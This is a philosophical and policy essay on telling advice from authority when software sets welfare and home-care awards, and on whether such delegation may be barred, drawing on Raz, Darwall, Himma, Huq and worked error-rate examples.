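# Barring AI systems from authority over human wellbeing, and telling authority from advice

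## What it means to put an AI system in charge of someone's wellbeing

Public agencies and insurers now use software to help decide who receives a benefit, how much home care a disabled person gets and whether a policy pays for a treatment. Some of these systems only gather information for an official, while others determine the outcome. Whether a society may forbid the second use is a question of both moral philosophy and administrative law. Answering it requires telling the two uses apart, which is difficult.

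Suppose a claimant who cannot get out of bed, wash or cook without help asks a public agency for 40 hours of home care a week. The agency's system calculates 28, an official signs the award, and the agency sends a letter granting 28 hours. That is four hours of help a day, when the claimant had asked for nearly six. The letter does not show whether the official or the system decided the number. The official may have spent an afternoon on the file, or ten seconds, or may have had no power to change the number.

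### Four arrangements behind one letter

The system may do no more than supply facts. It gathers the assessment answers and medical records and flags that the claimant lives alone, without showing a total, and the official works out the hours. It may instead recommend a figure, such as 28 hours, but there is no award until the official enters a number. It may also set the figure unless an official objects, so that 28 hours becomes the award after, say, ten working days if nobody steps in. Or it may set the figure for good, in which case the official's name still goes on the letter but the official cannot change the award.

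| What the system does | What the official receives | What happens if the official does nothing | Can the official change the figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies facts | A sorted file with no figure | No award | The official sets the figure |
| Recommends a figure | The file and "28 hours" | No award | Yes, by entering another number |
| Fixes the figure unless an official objects | Notice that 28 hours will take effect | An award of 28 hours | Yes, until the deadline |
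| Fixes the figure finally | A copy of the award | An award of 28 hours | No |

The column on inaction is the most important. Officials can change the figure whether they receive a recommendation or have a right to object. But if an official with a right to object doesn't act because they are ill, overworked or indifferent, the claimant gets 28 hours instead of a delay.

Engineers have worked with finer scales than this for decades. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) included a ten-step scale in the *Automation* chapter of its 2003 design standard. At one step the system suggests a single option, and at the next it acts once the user approves. Higher up, it gives the user a limited time to veto, and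 at the top it acts with no human intervention. The chapter comes close to a bar when it advises against automation that goes beyond suggesting a preferred option for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. Under that advice, the home-care system could recommend 28 hours, but the recommendation could not become the award just because a timer ran out.

The same software can fill all four roles. Suppose the code that turns the claimant's file into 28 stays the same. If the agency hides the total on the official's screen, the system supplies facts. If the agency shows the total, the system recommends. If a timer copies the total into the award record, the official can only object, and if that record is locked, the official can't do even that. None of these changes affects the accuracy of the calculation, and an inspector couldn't tell from the calculation code alone whether the agency had put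 the system in charge.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, similarly argue that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is separately from how capable it is. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Feng, McDonald and Zhang take one request, for help with research on the economics of generative AI, through five roles for the user, from an operator who directs the work to an observer, while keeping the agent's model, tools and surroundings fixed. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, reaches a compatible view from six state and county systems, concluding that what a welfare algorithm does depends on the institution around it and not on the technology alone.

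A tool can also be given more to decide over time. The Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an assessment tool called ArPath in 2013, at first only to determine who was eligible for home-based care. From January 2016, the department combined it with a new method, Resource Utilization Groups, to set how many hours of attendant care each person received. Some recipients sued, alleging that the switch from nurses' assessments to an algorithm had cut their hours by 43 per cent on average, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

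### Authority, advice and the other terms

Authority is the standing to settle what another person must do or will get, so that the settlement replaces others' own judgement of the case. When an official with authority awards 28 hours, the care provider delivers 28, even if its staff privately think that 40 was right. (Philosophers say that such a ruling gives the staff a pre-emptive reason, one that replaces some of the reasons they would otherwise weigh.)

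A person or a system can also settle outcomes without any such standing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates authority in the full, normative sense from de facto authority, which a state has when people generally obey it because many of them believe it has the right to rule. That belief matters less for software, which has de facto authority if it settles outcomes in practice, whether or not it has any right to do so. *Automatic Authorities* (2024), by the philosopher Seth Lazar, uses the word in roughly this way. Its title refers to automated systems through which some people exercise power over others, by largely determining what those others can know, what they can have and which options are open to them. The term applies whether or not anyone ought to hold such power.

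Advice is a statement of what someone has reason to do or believe, and it leaves the decision to that person. The encyclopedia's example is a doctor's diagnosis, which gives the patient a reason to believe something, whereas an order would give a reason to act. An adviser has epistemic authority when he or she is so much more reliable than others on a subject that they have reason to believe whatever the adviser says about it. A doctor can have this kind of authority without having any right to make the patient take the pills.

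A recommendation, in the sense needed here, is a system's output proposing an outcome in a particular case, whatever effect it turns out to have. The figure of 28 on the official's screen is a recommendation even if every official in the building signs every figure. A decision is the act that fixes the outcome for the person affected unless someone later reverses it, so a right of appeal does not turn a decision back into a proposal. The European Union's AI Act uses the words a little differently. Its definition of an AI system, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) quote and explain, lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions side by side as kinds of output. That can mislead, since the same 28 may be a recommendation or settle the award, depending on what the agency has arranged to happen next.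 (Data protection law has its own term, the "solely automated" decision, which turns on whether a human took a meaningful part.)

Discretion is the freedom a rule leaves a decision-maker to choose between lawful outcomes. If a regulation entitles a claimant to "hours sufficient to meet the claimant's needs", an official might lawfully award 28 or 34, but if it sets the hours in a table, the official has no choice to make. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, told Arkansas that it could not use nurses' discretion to allocate hours of care, according to an email reported by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. As Dedyaev describes it, drawing on earlier research, writing a rule into software moves discretion from front-line staff to the people who design the system. Those designers can't soften the rule for one patient, as a nurse could,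 without rebuilding the system for everybody.

Finally, a wellbeing decision is one that directly affects how well a person's life goes, such as a decision about income support, care, treatment or livelihood. The home-care award clearly qualifies, but an agency's choice of email filter does not. The word "directly" leaves some hard cases. A fraud alert that immediately stops someone's payments has affected their income, while one that only opens an inquiry has not yet done so.

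### Three ways to arrive at 28

A rule-based program applies instructions that people wrote. Suppose the agency's table allows 10.5 hours a week for washing and dressing, 7 for meals, 7 for moving between bed and chair and 3.5 for medication. The program checks which needs the assessor ticked and adds up the hours, for a total of 28 if all four are ticked. The same answers always give the same total, and anyone with the table can redo the sum by hand. Points-based questionnaires work similarly. Homeless services in more than a thousand North American communities have used one family of them, the VI-SPDAT, in which a fixed rubric turns a household's answers into a score. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) points out that such scores often inform caseworkers' decisions without determining them.

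A statistical score comes from past cases. Developers take records of earlier claimants, with facts such as age and mobility on one side and the hours each person received on the other. A fitting procedure then finds the weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to the records. In the simplest version,

predicted hours = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

where each x is a fact about the claimant and each b is a number that the procedure estimated from the old records. Nobody wrote a rule that yields 28. The figure means that people with similar files tended to receive about 28 hours, which is a different thing from needing 28. Other scores estimate a risk, for example that a household will become homeless again within two years. Somebody then still has to choose the level of risk at which help begins.

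A language model is the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from large amounts of text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions. Given the claimant's file and a question about hours, it writes a reply one token at a time, usually choosing each one partly at random. Newer "reasoning" models first write out intermediate steps, which might include a sum like the one above. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, notes that general-purpose systems can still give inconsistent outputs for identical inputs. The claimant could therefore be given 28 hours in one run and 33 in the next.

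In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel and colleagues looked for this kind of variation using real intake data from homeless services in St. Louis. They asked several models which of two households should come first, repeated the question over many pairs, and built full rankings from the answers. The rankings differed between runs and between models, and they differed from the scores the services used.

A follow-up by Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separates two faults that are easy to confuse. Within a single run, a model may put household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, which no ranking can respect. The team measured this with a coefficient from the 1940s or thereabouts,

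ζ = 1 − T / Tₘₐₓ

where T is the number of such circles and Tₘₐₓ the largest number possible, so that a score of 1 means no circles at all. They also compared the finished rankings from one run to the next. Of three models, Llama was always the best on circles, while Qwen gave the most stable rankings. A model can therefore contradict itself rarely and still put the same people in a different order tomorrow. Stronger models have since appeared, so the exact scores will date quickly. The two checks will not.

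Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, the European definition of AI excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, so it would probably exclude the program that adds up hours from a table. Lazar thinks the label usually matters little, because automated systems raise many of the same moral and political issues whatever technique they use. That seems right from the claimant's point of view, but a bar that borrowed the legal definition could miss the simplest of the three programs.

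### What "may be barred" means

A bar is a rule that forbids people or institutions to let an AI system make a given kind of decision. It binds whoever would hand the decision over, such as the minister who orders the system or the manager who sets the timer. The software has no duties under it. Lazar argues that when a system only applies pre-programmed rules, people are subject to those who put it in place, but that a system that learns for itself and goes beyond its designers' control may exercise power itself. Even if so, a legislature that wanted to prevent this would have to direct the law at the people who run the system.

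"May" can be read morally or legally. The moral question is whether a bar would be justified, given its benefits and drawbacks for claimants. The legal question is whether a particular legislature or regulator has the power to impose it. The answers can differ, since a parliament may have full power to pass a foolish bar, and a regulator may be right that a bar is justified but have no power over the agencies concerned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction within political authority, between being justified in issuing and enforcing directives and having the power to create duties by issuing them, though that power is moral, not legal. Arkansas officials faced a legal limit on undoing a change, because the federal approval for their programme did not let them return to relying on nurses' judgement, whatever they thought of it.

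Both readings matter to current politics. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI Bill that would ban the most dangerous uses of AI. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), also says developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which is relevant to whom a bar should name. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, says Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on the subject during its G20 presidency in 2027.

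Burnham was discussing the most advanced models and the danger that they will start improving themselves without human direction, not care awards. But the proposal's first guardrail, of four, is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. In a benefits office, that could describe quite different arrangements. For example, an official who has ten working days to object to the figure of 28 can step in, at least formally.

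## How authority differs from advice

The words "award 28 hours" can express an order or a suggestion. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), blamed this kind of overlap for much confusion between command and counsel, his word for advice. People use "do this" for both, and readers then mistake one for the other, often choosing the reading that supports the conclusion they want.

### Command and counsel

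Hobbes separates them by the reason that the speaker offers. Someone who commands says "do this" and expects his own will to be reason enough. Someone who counsels says "do this" and argues from the good it will do the hearer. Hobbes concludes that a command serves the speaker's benefit and counsel the hearer's. (He distrusted advisers who press too hard, since anyone who urges at length is probably after something for himself.)

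The definitions also affect duty and blame. A person can have a duty to obey a command, for instance because he has promised obedience, but he can't have a duty to follow counsel, because if he ignores it the harm is his own. Whoever asks for counsel can't fairly punish the counsellor for it, since the person who asks "is author of it". David Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, quotes another passage of *Leviathan*, in which Hobbes says that when a subordinate with a duty to obey does something wrong on orders, the wrong belongs to the person who gave them.

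Parts of this account are weak. An agency that orders 28 hours of care should be acting for the claimant's benefit, but it is still giving an order. Owens adds that the definition of a command fits a request just as well. Hobbes also had two people in mind, while a home-care award involves at least three. The official receives the figure, but if it is too low, the claimant stays in bed. Hobbes leaves the hearer free to ignore advice because he hurts only himself by ignoring it. That reason doesn't apply to the official.

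Hobbes writes that counsel turns into a command if a man promises to follow it. An agency can likewise turn a recommendation into a command by instructing its officials to enter whatever figure appears on the screen, even if the figure is still labeled a recommendation.

### What a directive does to other reasons

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His account of this subjection, the most influential in the field, starts from ordinary reasons.

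An official with no directive to follow weighs first-order reasons, which are facts that count for or against an award. The claimant can't wash alone, which is a reason to award more hours, but a neighbour already cooks for her, which is a reason to award fewer. If a colleague suggests 28 hours, the official weighs that suggestion along with these facts.

An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain first-order reasons. Owens gives the example of an officer who orders a soldier to confiscate a car. The inconvenience to the motorist and the damage to the army's relations with the public still count against taking the car, but the soldier should not act on either, because weighing them was the officer's job. The order also gives the soldier a first-order reason to take the car. It is therefore what Raz calls a protected reason, which combines a reason to do something with a reason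 to disregard some of what counts against it.

This leads to the thesis that directives pre-empt other reasons. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, use the example of a posted speed limit, which gives a driver a reason to stay under it and also counts against working out the fastest safe speed for herself. In Raz's words, a directive is "not to be added to all other relevant reasons". It replaces some of them, mostly those it should already reflect. If the road authority set the limit at 50 because of a sharp bend, a driver who weighs both the limit and the bend counts the bend twice.

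Pre-emption does not exclude every reason, so the soldier should reconsider if the car's owner needs it to reach a hospital. Raz also allows people to judge a directive for themselves, so the driver can think the speed limit absurd, provided she obeys it.

Suppose the official has visited the claimant and believes 40 hours is right. If 28 is advice, the official can weigh it against what the visit showed and settle on 36. If 28 is a directive, the official should enter 28 despite what the visit showed.

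### The expert who cannot give orders

Raz thinks authority is normally justified when accepting it helps people follow the reasons that already apply to them better than they would by judging for themselves. The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall replied with a counterexample, which McBride (2011) sets out in full in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*. Darwall has good reasons to save for retirement. Suppose he would do best to simply follow a financial expert's directives, and nothing weighs against doing so. The expert seems to pass Raz's test, yet she has no standing to order him to invest. If he spends the money on a boat, he acts foolishly but does not disobey anyone.

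According to Star and Delmas, Darwall's explanation is that authority requires the standing to hold the other person to account, which good results cannot supply. He makes the same point about a talking alarm clock that plays the recording "You must get out of bed now!" The sleeper may be wise to treat the recording as binding, but owes the clock no explanation for staying in bed. Darwall thinks the same would be true if the sleeper hired a person to do the clock's job.

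Raz agreed that the expert has no authority over what Darwall does, but denied that she passes the test. Once she names a fund and Darwall believes it is the right one because she is an expert, he knows which fund to choose as well as she does, so an order from her would add nothing. Her authority is purely epistemic. Raz contrasts this with cases where there is nothing to know until someone decides. For example, no expert can discover the correct side of the road to drive on before a legislature picks one. The same is true of a boundary that existing reasons leave vague until someone fixes it. McBride points out that Raz's reply also works only if Darwall can know that the expert knows better, and declines to say which of the two is right.

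Raz's reply implies that, in home care, a system's accuracy about a claimant's condition gives it epistemic authority at most. A good assessor or program could report how far a claimant can walk, because that is a fact. But where the regulation lets an official award either 28 or 34 hours, there is no fact to report about which to choose, so somebody has to decide.

### Why being right is not enough

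Another legal philosopher, Kenneth Himma, argues in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me* (2007) that experts rarely need even the power to pre-empt. His example is a doctor who tells a patient to eat more fruit and vegetables. If the patient can get the whole benefit of the doctor's knowledge by giving the advice great weight, then treating it as binding adds no benefit and takes away her freedom to act on her own assessment. Himma allows exceptions where the gap in competence is very large, because a patient who can't evaluate the advice at all may do serious harm by second-guessing it. But he notes that people with cancer or AIDS often check a generalist's recommendations against recent research. Even if they should usually accept the recommendations, that shows only that the recommendations deserve a lot of weight.

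Himma also argues that knowing better gives nobody a right to command. A patient might be right to treat a doctor's word as final, but the doctor would still have no right to rule the patient. Himma tests this with an adviser who is never wrong about morality. Everyone ought to do what this adviser says, but only because it is right whether or not the adviser says so. The adviser also has no right to punish anyone who refuses.

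He then imagines two countries. Officials in Coercia are never wrong about what the law should require, but they despise their citizens and ignore everything they say. Officials in Consentia have ordinary judgement, win elections and listen. Coercia passes a test of accuracy alone, while the test gives no result for Consentia. Himma reasonably takes this as a fault in the test.

Star and Delmas defend Raz, mainly against Darwall. Suppose a man hires a life coach to improve his work habits, and the coach orders him to get up at seven. If he stays in bed, people can criticise him as imprudent, even if they wouldn't call it a moral wrong. Star and Delmas question why authority should exist only where moral blame does. They suspect that we resist seeing authority in such cases because we so rarely know what is best for another adult. They think it would no longer seem odd to say that a teacher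 had authority over a student if the teacher knew completely what was best for the student, and the student had good grounds for believing this.

One objection is that the man hired the coach, so the contract may be the only source of the coach's authority. A stranger who had secretly gathered equally accurate information about the man would have no authority to give him orders. Star and Delmas answer that the stranger lacks well-grounded trust, which explains the difference without appealing to a contract. They even accept that an alarm clock could have authority, if following it reliably makes people act better on the reasons they already have.

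This is a fair defence of the idea that a person may have good reason to do exactly as an expert says, but a weaker defence of the idea that the expert has authority over that person. Once Star and Delmas set blame aside, the coach's "authority" looks very much like excellent advice. The coach also binds only the client, whereas an award sets what a care provider must deliver and limits what the claimant will get.

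Himma (2024), by contrast, argues in *The Nature of Authority* that an alarm clock can't hold authority over action, because only self-aware beings who can communicate, reason and care about how things turn out can do so. His evidence is how people use the word "authority", so his argument can't show whether software settles home-care awards in practice. But if he is right and the agency locks 28 into the record, any authority behind that number belongs to the agency.

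### Advice that takes the decision away

Owens argues that advice often leaves the decision with the person who receives it only in principle, not in fact. A patient who does what a doctor advises lets the doctor make the decision, although nobody has commanded or obeyed (Owens calls "doctor's orders" a grumpy metaphor). A patient who can't weigh the medical reasons sets them aside, much as the soldier does. The patient may even have a duty to follow the advice, for example after promising an insurer to do so.

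Owens therefore looks at how the duty arises. To command someone is to communicate an intention to create a duty by that very communication. The promise to the insurer creates the patient's duty, and the doctor can't create one just by announcing it. This distinction affects who takes the blame.

A command transfers responsibility to the person who gives it, whereas someone who makes a request only shares responsibility with the person who agrees to it. When a soldier obeys a valid order to confiscate a motorist's car, the motorist should complain to the officer who gave the order, because the officer has taken over responsibility for the confiscation. The soldier is still responsible for checking that the order is within the officer's powers and isn't monstrous, and for anything the order left open, such as how roughly to treat the motorist. By contrast, suppose Tom asks his friend James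 to help him move house on a day when James's family needs him, and James goes. The family may blame Tom for asking, but James is still responsible for going.

Few workplaces clearly separate commands from requests. Owens observes that managers prefer to ask or persuade and to keep their authority in reserve, and that employers often find it useful to leave people unsure whether they have heard a request or an order. A benefits manager who "encourages" officials to accept the system's figure may be creating this uncertainty. If the officials are free to refuse, then on Owens's account they answer for every award they sign, and "the system recommended it" is no better a defence than "Tom asked me". If the manager has ordered them to accept the figure, the manager answers for the awards. In either case, the software can't take over responsibility for what an official does.

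### When the adviser is a machine

Raz's idea of pre-emption has a counterpart for belief. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that if I trust someone else's way of forming beliefs on a subject more than my own, that person's belief should replace my other reasons on the question rather than being added to them. Raz similarly thought that people benefit from expert advice only if they let it pre-empt their own assessment of the evidence.

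McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, accepts that epistemic authority exists but doubts that it consists in pre-emption, where an expert's view replaces the listener's own reasons. A gardener who copies a neighbour's methods isn't obeying the neighbour, who has not told anyone to do anything. The case for authority is stronger when the expert tells the listener something. Even then, an official can decide not to act on what a home visit showed, but it is much less clear what it would mean to hold a reason for belief and disregard it in the same way.

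Whether software can have epistemic authority depends on whether an authority must have beliefs and be able to give its reasons, or need only be in a better position to supply reliable knowledge. The philosopher Rico Hauswald favours the second view and writes of "artificial epistemic authorities". In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) builds on Hauswald's work and asks what a user should do with the output of such a system. One answer, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, is that the output should replace the user's own reasons. The other is that the user should weigh the output together with those reasons, as part of the total evidence.

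The case for replacement rests on track records. Suppose a system and an official each judge whether 100 claimants are eligible for care. The system gets 90 right and the official 70, and their errors are unrelated. On average, they will disagree on 34 claimants, and the system will be right on 27 of those. An official who always defers to the system gets 90 right, while one who keeps their own view in a random third of the disagreements gets about 83.

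But officials need not choose at random when to disagree. Suppose the official holds out in only seven cases, each time because the file was missing a fact, and is right in five. The total rises to 93. The choice between replacing and weighing therefore depends largely on whether people can tell when disagreeing is worthwhile, which is an empirical question.

Lange favors weighing over pre-emption. He argues that the usual objections to pre-emption are stronger when the expert is a machine. Users may assume that a system with a good record has already taken account of whatever they know. A human expert can hesitate or contradict herself in ways that warn the listener, and Lange thinks AI systems give no such signs. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favor of an unexplained output also has no other reasoning to replace it. These last two points apply well to a bare risk score but less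 well to a language model, which can express doubt and write out steps, although a user can't assume that those steps produced the answer.

He then proposes that users defer to a system with a proven advantage unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
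- The user has a reason of their own that the system plausibly did not consider.

If the claimant's daughter used to help every evening but moved abroad last week, the official has a reason of the last kind not to defer to the figure of 28.

This rule is closer to preemptionism than Lange's description of it suggests. When none of the conditions holds, the user defers, and their own reasons make no difference to the answer. Unlike a preemptionist, Lange requires the user to keep looking for exceptions, which takes time and some remaining skill. He also concludes that few current systems qualify for this kind of deference, though some narrow medical-imaging tools come close. Greater capability alone would not refute this conclusion, because he also requires continuing checks on reliability and a way for users to notice when something has gone wrong.

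### Five questions to ask of a system

A single label such as "advisory" can hide several facts about a system, and they don't always point the same way.

1. **Does the output bind?** Look for a rule that gives someone a duty to act on the figure because the system produced it. The rule may be in a staff manual or a manager's email. It also matters *whom* the output binds. An official may be free to change 28 before signing, while the care provider has no such freedom afterwards.

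2. **Does the output replace judgement?** An official may have every right to disagree and still let 28 stand in for a view of their own, as Owens's patient does with a doctor. Himma's advice to give an expert great weight assumes that the listener has something to weigh it against.

3. **Can the official decline it without cost?** Himma (2026), in *Practical Authority as Grounded in a Plausible Claim of Right*, argues that a directive has authority only if some penalty backs it, one likely to deter enough people from ignoring it. The penalty can be mild. A failing grade is enough for a teacher. The person giving directions also needs a claim of right that comes from the rules of the institution and that people treat as plausible, which is why a hostage-taker has power but no authority. An agency's management has such a claim over its staff. If it makes every departure from 28 count against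 an official at the annual review, it has attached a penalty as well, and the "recommendation" is close to a directive.

4. **Who must give reasons?** If officials must explain a change but not an acceptance, the rules treat 28 as correct until someone shows otherwise.

5. **Who answers for error?** There should be a person or body to whom the claimant can take a complaint, and who can't pass it on by pointing at the software.

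Two imaginary offices use the same home-care system. In both, the system recommends 28 hours, and there is no award until an official enters a number.

| Question | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Does 28 bind the official? | No | No |
| Does it replace the official's judgement? | Unlikely: the official records a figure before seeing 28 | Probably: the official sees 28 first and has four minutes for the file |
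| Can the official decline it without cost? | Yes | No: a change needs a two-page form and a manager's approval |
| Who must give reasons? | The official, for every award | Only an official who changes the figure |
| Who answers for a wrong award? | The official who signed it, and the agency | Unclear: the manager blames the official, who blames the system |

Under the rules of both offices, the system only advises and a person makes every decision, and either office could truthfully tell a claimant so. In practice, though, the system probably decides most awards in Office B. The arrangement there also gives the claimant the drawbacks of both an order and advice. Nobody has ordered the official to accept 28, so no superior has taken over responsibility for it, yet an official who wants to award 36 must spend an afternoon justifying it.

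The agency could fix much of this without changing the software. It could stop requiring the manager's approval and ask for a short written reason with every award, including those that match the recommendation. Four minutes per file would still be too little time, which is a staffing problem.

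## Whether deciding better gives a system the right to decide

An agency that lets software make home-care awards will probably argue that the system should decide if it gets more awards right than officials do. Darwall and Himma deny that better judgement is enough for authority. Raz's theory supports the agency's argument best, because it makes authority depend on how well people act when they accept that authority.

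### Raz's two conditions

Raz's test, which Darwall's financial expert seemed to pass, is called the normal justification thesis. According to this thesis, the normal way to show that someone has authority over another person is to show that the other person would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by treating the first person's directives as binding than by acting on those reasons directly (quoted in full in Quigley 2023, *Against Deference to Authority*).

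The thesis applies person by person and subject by subject. In Raz's example, a pharmacologist may do better to rely on her own knowledge than on the law when judging whether a drug is safe to take, but she should still defer to the law on other subjects. A system could likewise have authority over a new official but not over a specialist nurse.

*Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) applies this account to government decisions made with AI. In home care, the result of Raz's test depends on whose reasons are at stake. An official has a duty to award each claimant what the regulation entitles them to. If the official does this more often by entering the system's figure, the system passes the test for the official.

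The system may not pass the thesis's test for the claimant. The award changes what she gets but not what she must do, and a figure that is too low doesn't help her act on any reason she has. The thesis can therefore justify the official in deferring to the system, but the agency's power over the claimant needs another basis, such as the statute behind the scheme. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues more generally that the thesis fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate.

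Raz adds an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where acting for the best reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. The choice of whom to marry does not meet this condition, since a person may reasonably prefer their own worse choice to a better one they were ordered to make.

Some wellbeing decisions are exceptions for the same reason. Claimants decide whether to have an operation, whether to move into a care home and who may wash them. On Raz's account, a system can't gain authority over these choices, however well it predicts the results.

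The number of hours an agency pays for is different, because the agency is spending public money on somebody else. An official can't object to automating that decision by saying that people should run their own lives, since the decision is about the claimant's life. The claimant can't use the condition to set her own award either. The condition therefore leaves most decisions by agencies and insurers open to automation.

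An institution's decision can still include a personal one. Suppose the system arrives at 28 hours by assuming that the claimant goes to bed at seven, because one evening visit costs less than two. The agency was entitled to decide how much care to fund, but not when she goes to bed. Or suppose an insurer pays for only one of two treatments and the patient can't afford the other. The insurer has decided only how to spend its own money, but the patient can no longer choose between the treatments.

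### A thousand claims

Suppose an agency has 1,000 claims, each with a correct answer of yes or no. The system gets 900 right and the official 800, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 720 claims and both are wrong on 20. They disagree on the other 260, of which the system gets 180 right and the official 80.

An official who always defers gets 900 right instead of 800, so the system passes Raz's test for that official. But the test compares only two policies, and the official could also follow the system by default and override it now and then. On a yes-or-no claim, every override either fixes an error or adds one:

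correct answers = 900 + errors fixed − errors added

An official who fixes 60 errors and adds 20 gets 940 claims right, more than either the system or the official could alone. The most they could get right together is 980, because neither would notice the 20 claims that both get wrong.

Raz considered and rejected a middle course of this kind. In a passage that Quigley quotes, he imagines someone who treats an authority's judgement as 20 per cent stronger than it seems and then decides for themselves. Raz replies that whenever this person still disagrees with the authority, they make mistakes at the same rate as before. He is right about an official who cannot tell which disagreements to pursue. As in the earlier example of 100 claimants, an official who overrides at random does worse than one who always defers.

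Quigley objects that Raz assumes people have no further information, although further information is usually what makes someone confident enough to resist an authority. A person with no general expertise may know one decisive fact about one case, which Quigley calls "accidental expertise". In his example, a pandemic travel ban divides a country into districts, and someone's sick relative lives a few streets away, across a boundary. That person has no special knowledge of epidemics but has good reason to doubt that the ban should apply in this case. Because nobody can list such facts in advance, Quigley proposes that people obey by habit but stop to think for themselves when something looks suspicious.

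The official who reaches 940 has roughly this habit. That counts against full pre-emption, in which the system's answer replaces the official's own reasons, but only if more than half of the official's overrides are right. An official who passes that test today may fail it after a software update, as the fourth row of this table shows.

| What happens | System alone | Errors fixed | Errors added | Correct in total |
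|---|---|---|---|---|
| The official always defers | 900 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| The official overrides well | 900 | 60 | 20 | 940 |
| The official overrides a random quarter of disagreements | 900 | 20 | 45 | 875 |
| The system improves, and the official is as skilled as before | 970 | 18 | 22 | 966 |
| The official shares most of the system's blind spots | 900 | 15 | 13 | 902 |

The skilled official catches three quarters of the catchable system errors (60 of 80) and wrongly overrides the system in one in nine of the disagreements in which it is right (20 of 180). If the system improves to 970 correct claims and the official's rates stay the same, there are far fewer errors to catch but about as many chances to override the system wrongly. Overriding does more harm than good once the system gets more than about 964 claims right.

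The last row drops the assumption that the official's errors are unrelated to the system's. Here the official works from the same assessment form as the system, and so correctly decides only 20 of the 100 claims the system gets wrong. The official is still right on 800 claims, but overriding the system now adds almost nothing.

Alternatively, the agency could assign claims by type. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 claimants have a rare condition, and the system gets 25 of their claims right while the official gets 40. If the agency sends those 50 to the official and leaves the other 950 to the system, the total is 875 + 40 = 915. That is lower than 940, but officials would not need to be good at judging when to doubt the system. This policy also fits Raz's point about the pharmacologist, and a legislature could write it as a narrow bar.

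### The case against a right to a human decision

In practice, officials may not override a tool's predictions well. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq cites studies in which probation officers made a risk tool's predictions less accurate by adjusting them. The studies are from 2018 and earlier, so the tools were simpler than those agencies can buy now, but the arithmetic above suggests that better tools make the problem worse.

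Huq asks more broadly whether people should have a right to a human decision, such as the one in European data protection law. He sorts the arguments for such a right into four groups and rejects all of them.

The first family concerns accuracy. Huq finds that machine-learning tools often make fewer errors overall than people on tasks that either can do. He gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which gave in to pressure from residents in 2018 and replaced a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes with human choices that found far fewer. He takes unequal errors between social groups more seriously. A tool generally cannot equalise all the common measures of false positives at once, and some groups may fare worse. But human decisions can have the same imbalance and more errors overall, so he treats this as a separate problem of equality.

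The second family of arguments starts from the person affected, who may want to take part in the decision or to give reasons. Huq doubts that a human decision-maker shows more respect than a machine does. A claimant who has to explain her incontinence to a hurried stranger may prefer a machine. She may hope that an official will bend the rule for her, but nobody has a right to mercy, because it is discretionary. The law also often fixes in advance which facts count, so reasons based on other facts can't change the outcome. If the system ignores a fact that should count, Huq would correct the system for everyone instead of sending each claimant to a person, who may add more errors than they remove.

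That is good advice for an agency planning the next version of its system, but it doesn't help a claimant who can't get out of bed this week. Huq weighs long-run error rates against individual corrections, but an agency could both reduce its error rate and correct individual decisions.

The third family concerns how the state behaves. People say the state should have reasons for what it does and treat each person as an individual. Huq replies that many official acts, such as street stops and a court's refusal to hear an appeal, come without reasons, and that a system's designers build reasons into it when they choose its data and its goal. This reply seems hasty. The designers' reasons explain why the system uses age and mobility, but they may not explain why a claimant got 28 hours when she had asked for 40.

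On individual treatment, Huq borrows an example about a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend who walks past believes it because it looks blue to her. If the screen was red, the owner was unlucky, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight. Only the friend's evidence depends on what the screen was showing. Huq thinks this matters when the state assigns blame, because people have less reason to behave well if punishment doesn't depend on what they did. He sees no general objection to using evidence about groups for predictions, which are what most government tools produce.

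A care award fits neither description well. It involves no blame, but it is more than a prediction because it depends on what one person needs now. A score built from similar people's files is like the owner's belief, and a home visit is like the friend's look at the screen. Huq rightly adds that a machine can use evidence about an individual and that people often rely on evidence about groups. The example therefore supports a rule that somebody must examine the claimant, whether a person or a machine then sets the hours.

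The fourth family of arguments concerns effects beyond the single case. Automation makes state power cheaper to use, so officials may use it more. People may trust machines too much. Large organisations gain power over individuals, and the law may stop developing if nobody has to think about unusual cases. Huq has some sympathy for these concerns, but he argues that a right held by scattered individuals is a poor remedy for them and suggests audits and direct limits on concentrated power instead.

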